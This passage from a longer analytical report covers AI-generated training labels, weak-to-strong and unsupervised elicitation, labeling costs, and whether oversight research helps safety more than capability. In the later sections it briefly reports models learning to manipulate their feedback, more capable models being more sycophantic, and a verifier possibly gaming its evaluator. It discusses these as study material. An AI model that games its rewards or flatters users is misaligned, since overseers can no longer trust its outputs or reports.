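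The small model helped find a problem early, but Drayson changed other settings between trials, so the trials don't isolate the effect of the mixture. Jupiter-N is also weak evidence about pretraining, because its final training run took just over nine hours on eight chips. For the largest part of the data, Drayson used the 120B model itself to select examples, keeping the 30,000 out of 226,000 command-line examples for which its predicted continuations were least certain.

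### A small model as an early teacher

A small model can also teach a larger one directly during pretraining. If a text reads "She poured a cup of tea", ordinary training shows the model only that "tea" came next. A teacher might give "tea" a probability of 50% and "coffee" 40%, which conveys more about what could have followed. Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, combine the two signals:

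training loss = ⅓ × loss on the actual next token + ⅔ × loss against the teacher's probabilities

In one experiment, a 2.8B-parameter student learned from a 1.5B-parameter teacher for only the first 36,000 of its 208,000 training steps. A weak teacher is fairly reliable on easy text, which models tend to learn first, but it holds the student back on harder text later. The student averaged 47.9 on 28 tasks with the teacher only at the start, 47.3 with no teacher, and 44.4 with the teacher throughout.

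Most of that last improvement came from a single task, LAMBADA, which asks for the final word of a passage. The time saving doesn't depend on LAMBADA, because even without it the student matched the average score of the model trained without a teacher after 146,000 steps. Rawat and colleagues put the saving at about 28% after accounting for the time spent running the teacher.

Their figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Since the teacher has 54% as many parameters as the student and trained for the same number of steps, training it from scratch would take roughly 54% as much compute as the student's ordinary run. The method therefore saves compute only if the developer already has a suitable small model or can use one teacher for several students. Rawat and colleagues point out that developers often have such a model from an earlier generation or from preliminary experiments.

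### Where these methods come from

These methods come mainly from older work on data selection and machine learning, with little input from alignment research. Xie and colleagues compare DoReMi with Moore-Lewis selection, a 2010 method that favours text which a model of the target domain predicts better than a general model does. They also discuss active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it will learn from, and took their weighting rule from research on making models perform well across different groups of data. Quality classifiers have a similar history. In 2020, OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and other selected text.

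DoReMi came out in May 2023, before Burns and colleagues' paper on weak-to-strong generalization. Rawat and colleagues' paper, which most closely resembles the Burns paper, came out after it. Rawat and colleagues cite the Burns paper once, in their discussion of related work, as an example of using small models for alignment rather than pretraining. They say the closest work to their own is a 2022 paper on teaching a language model with a smaller one.

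## How much have these methods cut the cost of frontier training?

AI labelers have probably saved the developers of the most capable models a few percent of what those models would otherwise have cost. No developer has published the figures needed to check this, and the evidence fits anything from under 1% to about 20%. The estimate multiplies three quantities:

saving = label share × replaceable fraction × (1 − price ratio)

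The label share is the part of the budget that would be spent on human labels if people did all the labeling. The replaceable fraction is the part of that spending that goes to labels a model could supply without making the trained model worse. The price ratio is the price of an AI label divided by the price of the human label it replaces. The formula covers only savings on labels, so any computing saved by selecting pretraining data would be additional.

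### The price of a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated what it costs to have a person or a model choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. For the model, they used OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, which were $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written. The labeler read 830 tokens on average and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, so a label cost

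2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

The human price is based on Google Cloud's labeling service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. At that rate, labeling a post and its two summaries, 304 words in total, cost $0.67. The AI label cost about 9% as much.

Both figures are list prices, and the labeler in the experiments was Google's own PaLM 2, not GPT-4. Lee and colleagues also note that they excluded the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeler.

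*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger difference. The study ranked nine answers to each prompt, which makes 36 possible pairs. Labeling them with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo cost ¥0.32 per prompt. The paper gives the price of human labeling as ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators judging each pair, and about ¥150 per prompt.

Those two human prices don't match, since 36 pairs at ¥6.3 each would cost ¥226.8, and ¥150 would cover only about 24 pairs. Annotators could have skipped pairs whose order followed from earlier choices, but Li and colleagues don't mention this. The discrepancy hardly affects the price ratio, which is about 0.2% with the lower figure and 0.1% with the higher one.

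Even the gap between 9% and 0.2% makes little difference to the savings. At 9%, a developer already saves 91% of the price of each label it replaces, so a free labeler would add only another 9 percentage points. Further price cuts therefore do little for this part of the estimate, although there have been many. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a rapid fall in the cost of reaching any given level of capability, and in September 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

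An AI label can still be expensive if the labeler generates a lot of reasoning. If Lee and colleagues' labeler had generated 5,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 61, each label would have cost $0.65 at the same prices, almost as much as the human label. Judging a difficult proof or a large program can easily take that much reasoning.

Human labeling has moved towards more expensive work. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces for training models. An environment might imitate a spreadsheet program and include a task such as building a table of revenue by region. Each task comes with a grader that scores the model's attempts. Several interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare tasks costing $20,000.

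An expert who writes one of these tasks supplies a way to tell good work from bad, as a label would, though the tasks aren't labels in the narrow sense. At Lee and colleagues' prices, a $1,000 task costs as much as about 1,500 human preference labels.

### How much human labeling can AI replace?

For ordinary chatbot preferences, AI labels can replace nearly all human labels. Lee and colleagues trained some policies on AI labels and others on human labels, then had people compare the results. The AI labeler was much larger than the policies.

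| Task | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the fine-tuned starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two trained policies directly, they had no significant preference. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have swayed the raters, but their results remained close after adjusting for length. Training with a labeler the same size as the policy also improved the summaries, which beat the starting model's 68% of the time.

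The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this does not extend to every kind of label. Their AI labeler agreed with human evaluators on 78% of answer pairs for open-ended questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It tended to favor detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong. After training on its labels, the policy won more comparisons against its earlier version, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points.

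Li and colleagues fixed this by giving the labeler the correct answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose to 80% or more, and satisfaction ended 2.08 points above where it started. The cost per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, but that excludes the correct answers, which came mostly with public datasets. A developer using its own questions would have to pay someone for the answers.

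The most relevant test for frontier training comes from Anthropic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a base model label its own training data, with no human labels at all. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together:

score = α × sum over all examples of log P(label | the example and every other labeled example) − number of contradictions

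The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The model can do this if the labels all follow one idea it understands, such as whether a solution is correct. The constant α sets this term's weight. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. Without it, labeling everything "true" would also score well, because those labels are easy to predict.

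Checking every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, and the model predicts its label from the ones already there.
3. It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the changes if the score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects them, and it becomes stricter as the search goes on.
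5. It repeats this, sometimes returning to examples it has already labeled, so early mistakes can be corrected.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels. A Llama model trained this way scored 77.0% at judging solutions to grade-school math problems, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. It scored 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on crowd workers' labels.

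Wen and colleagues then had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. They used each reward model to train a Sonnet-based assistant with reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels for those two subjects were better.

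That is strong evidence that a developer can replace human preference labels for a large model. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, rather than people. If that reward model's judgements resemble those of the Sonnet base model, the comparison would favour the assistant trained on Sonnet's own judgements. Anthropic's later production trial of a weak-to-strong method, also on Sonnet 4, found no clear benefit, so one method's success doesn't carry over to other ways of avoiding human labels.

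Researchers outside Anthropic have had similar results with ICM on moral judgements. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four open models on everyday claims such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Three of the four did slightly better after training on ICM's labels than on human ones. ICM did much worse on utilitarian comparisons, where two of the models reached only 60%. ICM also needs a lot of computing, so the study used just 2,024 of about 1.7 million available examples.

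ICM can only find concepts the model has already learned. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing about poetry implies that preference, so ICM did no better than chance. A developer's own rules, such as how an assistant should handle a medical emergency, could present the same problem. People would still have to write down the rules and check that the model applies them correctly. Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods often follow a distracting feature of the data, which is another reason for such checks.

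### When is it worth buying good labels?

A developer can combine human and AI labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked for the best mix under a fixed budget. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, from a 0.5B model, at $0.10. They trained an 8B Llama model first on the weak labels, then on the correct ones.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that should be weak |
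|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

With very little money, a developer can't afford enough correct labels to teach the model the task, so many weak ones work better. With more money, correct labels can improve the model further after it has learned what it can from weak ones. At the largest budgets, any money spent on weak labels was wasted.

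The prices are invented, and Mallen and Belrose note that the labels they have in mind would cost far more than $1. The weak labeler also had to learn the task from 8,000 correct labels. At these prices, a developer who had to train one the same way would spend $8,000 on correct labels, on top of the cost of the weak labels.

This experiment suggests that frontier developers, who have large budgets, should keep buying good labels for anything important. But larger models also needed fewer of them. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU questions after fine-tuning on only ten correct examples, although it had already been through OpenAI's post-training. A better base model can reduce labeling costs without any AI labeler.

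These experiments mostly concern cheap labels, and replacing even a large number of those may save a developer little. Suppose a developer buys a million preference labels at $0.67 each and 10,000 expert tasks at $1,000 each. Using AI for every preference label would replace 99% of the purchases but only 6% of the spending. Savings depend much more on whether AI can also write the expert tasks and their graders, which none of these studies tested.

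### How much of the budget goes on labels?

Estimates of labels' share of the cost vary widely, mainly because they compare labels with different things. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compared the combined 2024 revenue of labeling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The labeling total was about 3.1 times as high, which would make labels 76% of the two together.

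That comparison counts everything the labeling companies sold, to any customer, but only the final training run of each model, which is a small part of what developers spend on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

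If those proportions also hold for the developers in Zhu and Kang's sample, labels' share of the combined total falls to between 23% and 41%. That is probably still too high because some of the labeling companies' revenue came from other customers, though it also leaves out developers' in-house labeling.

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computing, according to Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent in AI* (2026). The remaining $2.9 billion, or 30%, had to cover labels, salaries and everything else. The label share was therefore well below 30%, but Epoch AI could not separate out staff costs, and nobody outside the company can tell how far below it was.

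Investors and industry insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine* put spending on training data at over $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies, or roughly $2 billion each. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 is about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure, which would therefore be about $9.5 billion. If OpenAI also spent $2 billion on data in 2025, data would be about 17% of its combined spending on data and research computing.

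Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic spent half of the $1 billion in those six months, environments would have made up about 8% of its combined spending on environments and computing.

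| Label or data spending | Computing it is compared with | Labels as a share of both |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling companies' revenue, 2024 | Final runs of leading models | 76% |
| The same | All research computing, estimated from final runs | 23–41% |
| About $2 billion per large developer, 2025 | OpenAI's research computing, about $9.5 billion | 17% |
| Anthropic's discussed spending on environments, about $0.5 billion per half-year | Its research and internal computing in early 2026, $5.93 billion | 8% |

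All four rows leave out staff, so labels' share of the whole budget would be lower. The last row also leaves out human data other than environments. Labels' share may have fallen since then. Anthropic's computing bill for all purposes was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $8.95 billion for the whole first half. Quarterly spending on labels would have had to more than double to keep up.

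Ordinary preference labels are now a tiny expense compared with frontier research and computing. Anthropic's research and internal computing cost about $33 million a day in the first half of 2026, enough to buy 49 million human labels at Lee and colleagues' price.

### Putting the estimate together

A label share of 10% is a reasonable middle value, given these figures. If AI can replace half of that spending at the prices Lee and colleagues calculated, the saving is

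0.10 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.06/0.67) ≈ 4.6%

The one-half figure is an assumption because no developer has reported the actual value. The table shows how much the result depends on this and the other two inputs.

| Case | Label share | Replaceable fraction | Price ratio | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 10% | 50% | 9% | 4.6% |
| High | 25% | 80% | 1% | 19.8% |

In the low case, a developer spends most of its labeling money on experts, and its AI labelers have to reason at length. In the high case, human data takes a quarter of the budget, and models can do most of the labeling at almost no cost. The middle case seems closer to the evidence than the high one, because the human labels that AI replaces most easily are also the cheapest.

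The formula uses the share of the budget that labels would take if a developer used no AI labelers. Real developers already use them, so their accounts show only the human labels that remain. Suppose human labels take 10% of a developer's current budget and AI supplies an equal number of similar labels. Those AI labels cost 0.9% of the current budget but would have cost another 10% if people had produced them. Without AI labelers, the budget would have been 9.1% larger, so the developer has saved 8.3% of that larger budget. Using the current 10% in the formula would give a saving of only 4.6%.

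This correction gives absurd results when AI supplies nearly all the labels. If 98% of the labels are synthetic, as NVIDIA reported for Nemotron-4 340B's post-training data, and the human labels take 10% of the budget, the same arithmetic gives a saving of 82%. The 82% figure holds only if the developer would otherwise have spent nearly five times its current budget on human labels.

### Cheaper labels can lead to more labeling

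Most developers would not have bought those labels from people at any realistic price. They would have trained on fewer examples and accepted a weaker model, so the labels make their models more capable but don't save them money.

Zhu and Kang's case studies illustrate this, although they use them to argue that human data is expensive. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computing and roughly 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 per example, human labeling would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. But Zhu and Kang don't know what MiniMax paid, and they acknowledge that another model could have supplied the examples. At $100 each, a company with $500,000 to spend on labels could have bought only 5,000. Counting the other 135,000 as $13.5 million saved would be misleading, because the company was never likely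 to buy them.

Cheaper labels can also increase total spending on them. At Lee and colleagues' prices, one human label costs as much as 11 AI labels. A developer who used to buy 100,000 human labels and now generates 1.1 million with AI saves almost nothing but gets much more training data. The developer might also find uses for labels that it would never have considered at $0.67 each, such as scoring every answer during reinforcement learning.

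Demand for human labels has grown at the same time. Scale AI earned about $870 million in 2024 and expected to earn $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. Zhu and Kang also calculate that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while the computing costs of final training runs grew 1.3-fold. They explain that the 88-fold figure largely reflects Mercor's growth from a very small base, so it is weak evidence about developers' budgets.

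AI labelers probably contributed to this growth by making experts' work more useful. For example, a model that can grade answers against a rubric lets a developer use an expert's rubric to score thousands of attempts, so the developer has more reason to pay for a good rubric. But the growth doesn't prove that AI labelers caused a rebound, because reinforcement learning on difficult tasks also grew quickly in the same period and would have raised demand for experts anyway.

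Cheap labels can also waste computing. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each reinforcement learning task, often more than they paid for the task itself. Suppose a task written by an expert costs $1,000 and an automatically generated one costs $100. Computing raises the totals to $3,400 and $2,500, so the expert's task is better value if the model learns less than 74% as much from the cheaper one.

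Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that developers will therefore favour quality over quantity and spend surprisingly large amounts on each task. The company has a commercial interest in that outcome. But its argument fits Mallen and Belrose's finding that good labels are the better purchase when the budget is large, and the argument gets stronger as computing makes up more of the cost.

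Total spending is therefore a poor guide to whether labeling has become more efficient. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, less than it now spends in an average week. Developers put most of what they save into training better models, so a method can cut costs substantially without ever reducing a company's total spending.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A different measure avoids some of these problems by asking how much extra computing would have produced the same improvement. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed it in 2023 under the name compute-equivalent gain:

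compute-equivalent gain = computing needed to match the result without the method / computing used with it

Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 points to a model's score on some test, and that training on AI-labeled data adds 4 points. Getting those 4 points by scaling up would have taken 10^(4/8), or about 3.2, times as much compute, so the gain is about 3.2. This figure doesn't depend on what the developer would have paid for human labels, so it can include the benefit of labels that would never have existed without AI.

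The compute-equivalent gain from AI labels depends on what they are compared with. Lee and colleagues' policies wrote about equally good summaries whether trained with AI or human labels, so the gain from switching to AI labels is about 1, even though each label cost 91% less. The gain would be greater than 1 compared with using no preference labels. Compute-equivalent gain therefore suits a developer who would otherwise have used no preference labels, while the price formula is better for one who would have bought human labels.

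Nobody can calculate the gain from the experiments described here, because neither Lee and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues trained models with different amounts of computing to see how quickly their scores rose. For some behaviour, extra computing might never match the effect of a few thousand labels, since more pretraining won't necessarily make a model refuse a harmful request. The measure works better for data selection, where both the method and the alternative affect the same pretraining run.

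Estimates of overall progress don't isolate the contribution of AI labelers either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models of a given capability become about three times cheaper to develop each year from the combined effect of new training techniques and better data. Because these improvements multiply, each one's share of the progress is measured on a logarithmic scale. If AI labelers accounted for a tenth of the progress, they would make development about 1.12 times cheaper each year (3^0.1). If they accounted for half, they would make it about 1.73 times cheaper (3^0.5).

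In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of pretraining loss, which had recently started falling faster. This too measures overall progress. Cheaper preference labels can't directly explain the change, because developers use them only after pretraining. Small models that select pretraining data could contribute to it, as could models that write some of the text.

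## Do these methods help safety more than capability, and would they exist without safety research?

Most of these methods would probably exist without safety research, though developers might have adopted some of them later than they did. It is harder to say whether they help safety more than capability, because most of the experiments measured only how many questions a model got right. The two questions need separate answers because a method that safety researchers invented may mostly speed up development, and one from ordinary machine learning may help with oversight.

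### Model-made labels before 2023

Researchers trained models on machine-made labels long before they worried about supervising superhuman AI. In self-training, a model learns from a few labeled examples, labels more itself, keeps the labels it is most confident about and trains again. The idea goes back at least to a 1965 paper by H. J. Scudder. In a well-known 1995 demonstration, David Yarowsky used self-training to distinguish between the meanings of words that have two, such as "plant" (a living thing or a factory). For "plant", his program first labeled the few sentences that contained the clue words "life" or "manufacturing". It then found other words typical of each group, used those to label more sentences, and repeated the process. The program was right about 96% of the time.

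In 2013, Dong-Hyun Lee popularised the term "pseudo-label" for a neural network's most probable answer when the network treats it as the correct label. From 2016, researchers at Stanford developed programmatic weak supervision, in which people write rough labeling rules instead of labels. Software estimates each rule's reliability from how often the rules agree, then combines their votes. The sentiment rules in Lang and colleagues' theory of weak-to-strong generalization are of this kind.

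Some of this work looks a lot like weak-to-strong training. In 2019, Google researchers had an image classifier label 300 million images, then trained a student of the same size or larger on those labels along with the original human ones. The student did better than its teacher and became the teacher for the next round. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to their training objective also closely resembles entropy minimisation, a 2004 technique for learning from partly labeled data.

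Safety researchers mainly contributed a new question to this work. Earlier researchers wanted the most accurate model they could get from the labels they had, while Burns and colleagues asked how much of a strong model's ability a teacher chosen to be weak could bring out.

### Debts to safety research

Some later work has visible links to safety research. Sun and colleagues acknowledge funding from Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme that OpenAI launched in December 2023. Their paper came out three months later, so the grant may have supported a project that was already under way. NVIDIA credits Burns and colleagues with inspiring how it made Nemotron-4's training data, but its round-by-round procedure also resembles Google's from 2019. Pretraining data selection has the weakest links to safety research, since it grew mostly out of older machine-learning work.

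Safety research probably contributed most to RLHF and AI feedback. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI began working on learning from human feedback in 2017, and a team there finished its first project on fine-tuning language models this way in 2019. Anthropic then developed Constitutional AI to make models harmless with fewer human labels. Other developers, including many that show little interest in supervising superhuman systems, now use both techniques.

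None of this shows how much sooner developers got the methods because of safety research. A citation is evidence that someone read a paper, but they might have had the same idea a month later without it. Better evidence would be dated internal records of why a team started a project and what it would have tried otherwise. It would also help to know how often other teams reached the same method independently, and how long they took.

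How much a method speeds up AI progress depends on how much it improves models, as well as on how much later it would otherwise have been found. Suppose a method gives a developer as much improvement as 30 days of ordinary progress, and someone else would have found it 12 months later. The developer's models are 30 days ahead for that year. After that, most of the lead disappears, and what remains comes from gains made during the year, such as extra revenue to spend on training. Finding a method a year early can therefore bring later AI systems forward by only a few days.

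### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is the most debated case. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made language models much more useful. One commentary from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the technique even to people who cared only about capability, because with RLHF a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion. That comparison measured how much people liked the replies, and RLHF did not give the small model the larger one's knowledge.

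Defenders of the research argue that safety work usually adds only a small part of total progress, because safety researchers aren't trying to speed up development and are far outnumbered by people who are. They also argue that developers would have needed something like RLHF anyway to sell their models, and that training on good example conversations might have worked nearly as well. One researcher who led some of the early work at OpenAI guesses that their own efforts from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

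The defenders also think alignment needs such methods. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same techniques for learning from expensive human judgements. Researchers can predict how RLHF will fail, but they learn more by building it and watching what happens. Holding RLHF back might also have led people to underestimate what models could do, so progress would have been more abrupt once they found out.

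Critics point to ChatGPT. In early 2023, one estimated that its release had added about $10 billion of investment in AI capability, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Defenders replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than GPT-3, was free, and was easy to use. They expected the public to notice how good language models had become by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

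The two sides disagreed less than it might seem from the $10 billion figure. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it, a share the main defender was willing to accept. The defender guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF accounts for half of the effect, it sped up progress by between half a week and 8 weeks across both estimates. These guesses leave out harms that are hard to express in weeks, such as drawing more companies into the race.

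So far, easy-to-hard generalization and weak-to-strong training have probably affected the pace of AI development much less than RLHF has. Anthropic's production trial of a weak-to-strong method found no clear benefit, and the leading mathematics and programming models rely on verifiable rewards.

### Is oversight research just capability research?

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that nobody should be trying to build an AI chief executive whose decisions no human could evaluate, an example people often use to motivate this research. It says developers should instead make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge. From that point of view, research on supervising harder tasks looks mostly like capability research.

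The post also rejects the excuse that someone else will do the research anyway. That may be true up to some tipping point, after which one person's refusal can affect what the whole field considers acceptable. A later addition to the post makes circularity the main complaint. If people trust a system because an AI assistant helped check it, they first need a reason to trust the assistant.

According to one reply, the danger comes from training very capable models, whatever jobs people give them. If developers keep building larger models but train them only on tasks with feedback from the outside world, they will get systems that are good at predicting and manipulating that feedback. On this view, safety researchers should press for limits on building such models, and making a model of a given size more useful may even reduce risk. The post responds that the two kinds of restraint don't conflict,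 since people worried enough to adopt one would probably adopt the other.

Another reply is that the objection also applies to the post's own proposal. The post says that making AI reliable at simple tasks will probably require models to learn more from each human label, because there isn't enough human labor. That would also make training cheaper, so someone who wants to avoid all research that helps capability would have to give up much of the post's proposal too.

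A third reply supports the original suspicion. Once models get close to human ability, companies will have strong commercial reasons to find training signals better than human labels, so safety researchers needn't do it for them. This argument doesn't apply to supervision of specifically human values, such as judging what is good for someone's wellbeing. Given that exception, it may make more sense to assess a method by what it improves than by what its inventors call it.

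### A test for differential help

A method helps safety differentially if it improves honesty, or behaviour that people can't check, by more than it improves accuracy when the developer spends the same amount. The two scores are usually on different scales, so it makes sense to compare the model with what ordinary progress would have produced:

differential gain = safety score with the method − safety score expected from ordinary training at the same accuracy

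Suppose ordinarily trained models in one family admit 50% of their mistakes at 60% accuracy and 56% at 70% accuracy. For the same cost, a new method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and the model now admits 58% of its mistakes. The differential gain is 2 points, because the other 6 would have come with the extra accuracy. If the model had reached the same 58% with its accuracy still at 60%, the differential gain would have been 8 points.

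Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to find out how closely a safety score follows general capability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, with more weight on the benchmarks that best separated the models. This single score captured about 71% of the variation.
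3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the last two, the correlation is 0.9. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark.

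| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, designed partly for oversight experiments | 0.78 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
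| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour in every row, so the last figure means more capable models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, which is easy to do with benchmarks like the first four. They conclude that many methods from scalable oversight are repackaged ways of improving capability. They also complain that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for step-by-step feedback that makes models better at mathematics. One example they give is Math-Shepherd, which supplied some of Sun and colleagues' step labels.

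The correlations don't fully support this conclusion. They show that more capable models score higher on GPQA and QuALITY, but an oversight experiment usually keeps the model the same and changes how people supervise it. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, for example, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it, although the assistant itself hadn't become more capable. Researchers likewise use PGR to compare different ways of training the same pretrained model. Ren and colleagues recognise that experiments can hold the model fixed, but they don't expect this to last, because researchers tend to stop doing it once a benchmark becomes popular.

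Critics raised other problems in the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the same team. Newer models are often more capable and have also had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect developers' habits rather than a property of the benchmark. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training. The team agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't establish causes, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that won't be solved just by making models larger.

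The same summary adds that safety researchers should ideally find training methods that make safety improve along with capability. If they succeeded, the correlation would rise. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a benchmark measures nothing new or that a safety method has worked so well that every capable model now benefits.

Correlations between safety and capability scores can also mislead when they come from only a few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on several benchmarks for AI agents. One safety score was the share of harmless records a model correctly identified as harmless. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across 20. On another safety measure, a judge that calls everything "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Any test of whether a method helps safety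 more than capability needs many models and a safety score on which such a trivial strategy does poorly.

Even with a good sample, there may be no single safety score to use. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability tend to rank models similarly, while those for refusals, bias or detecting unsafe content often don't. The safety benchmarks may still be good, since each may cover a different part of a broad idea, but a method that passes the test on one could fail it on another.

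### A score that separates honesty from accuracy

Calibration shows how a better measure can work. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result. Ren and colleagues point out that it combines two things:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

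Both terms are averages over confidence levels, and lower is better. Suppose model A is always 80% confident and right 90% of the time, while model B is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. A's score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and B's is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A gets the better score because it is right more often, even though B's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. The first term alone ranks B ahead. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the square root of the first term had a correlation of only 0.20.

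An easy-to-hard experiment could use this measure with little extra work. Researchers would train a model on easy problems, ask how confident it is in each of its answers to hard problems, and compare its confidence with how often it is right. If its calibration improved more than that of equally accurate models trained on hard problems, easy supervision would have taught it something about honesty as well as mathematics.

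### Applying the test to the experiments

Most of the experiments can't be judged by this test because they measured only accuracy. Sun and colleagues counted solved mathematics and programming problems, and Hase and colleagues counted correct answers to exam and trivia questions. Burns and colleagues included questions about ethics, but a model that correctly predicts what people consider wrong may still do it. Their reward-modeling task comes closer to measuring behaviour, and weak labels worked worst on that task.

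A few results do include a safety measure:

- In Lee and colleagues' study, AI labels led to more harmless replies than human labels did, and worked about equally well for helpfulness. This looks like a differential gain, but people can judge harmful replies fairly easily, so it says little about behaviour they can't check.
- The assistant that Anthropic trained without human labels did better on safety and worse on mathematics and code, though the scores came from another Anthropic model.
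- Canavan and colleagues' easy-to-hard probe could often spot malicious computer commands, but misleading features of the data defeated it in other tests.
- The second evaluator in DeepSeekMath-V2 led the verifier to invent fewer faults in proofs.

The last result fits the test best because the verifier's criticism became more honest without its scores becoming more accurate. The result came from a project to make a model better at mathematics. However, the second evaluator both provided part of the verifier's reward and measured the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write criticism that this evaluator rated highly.

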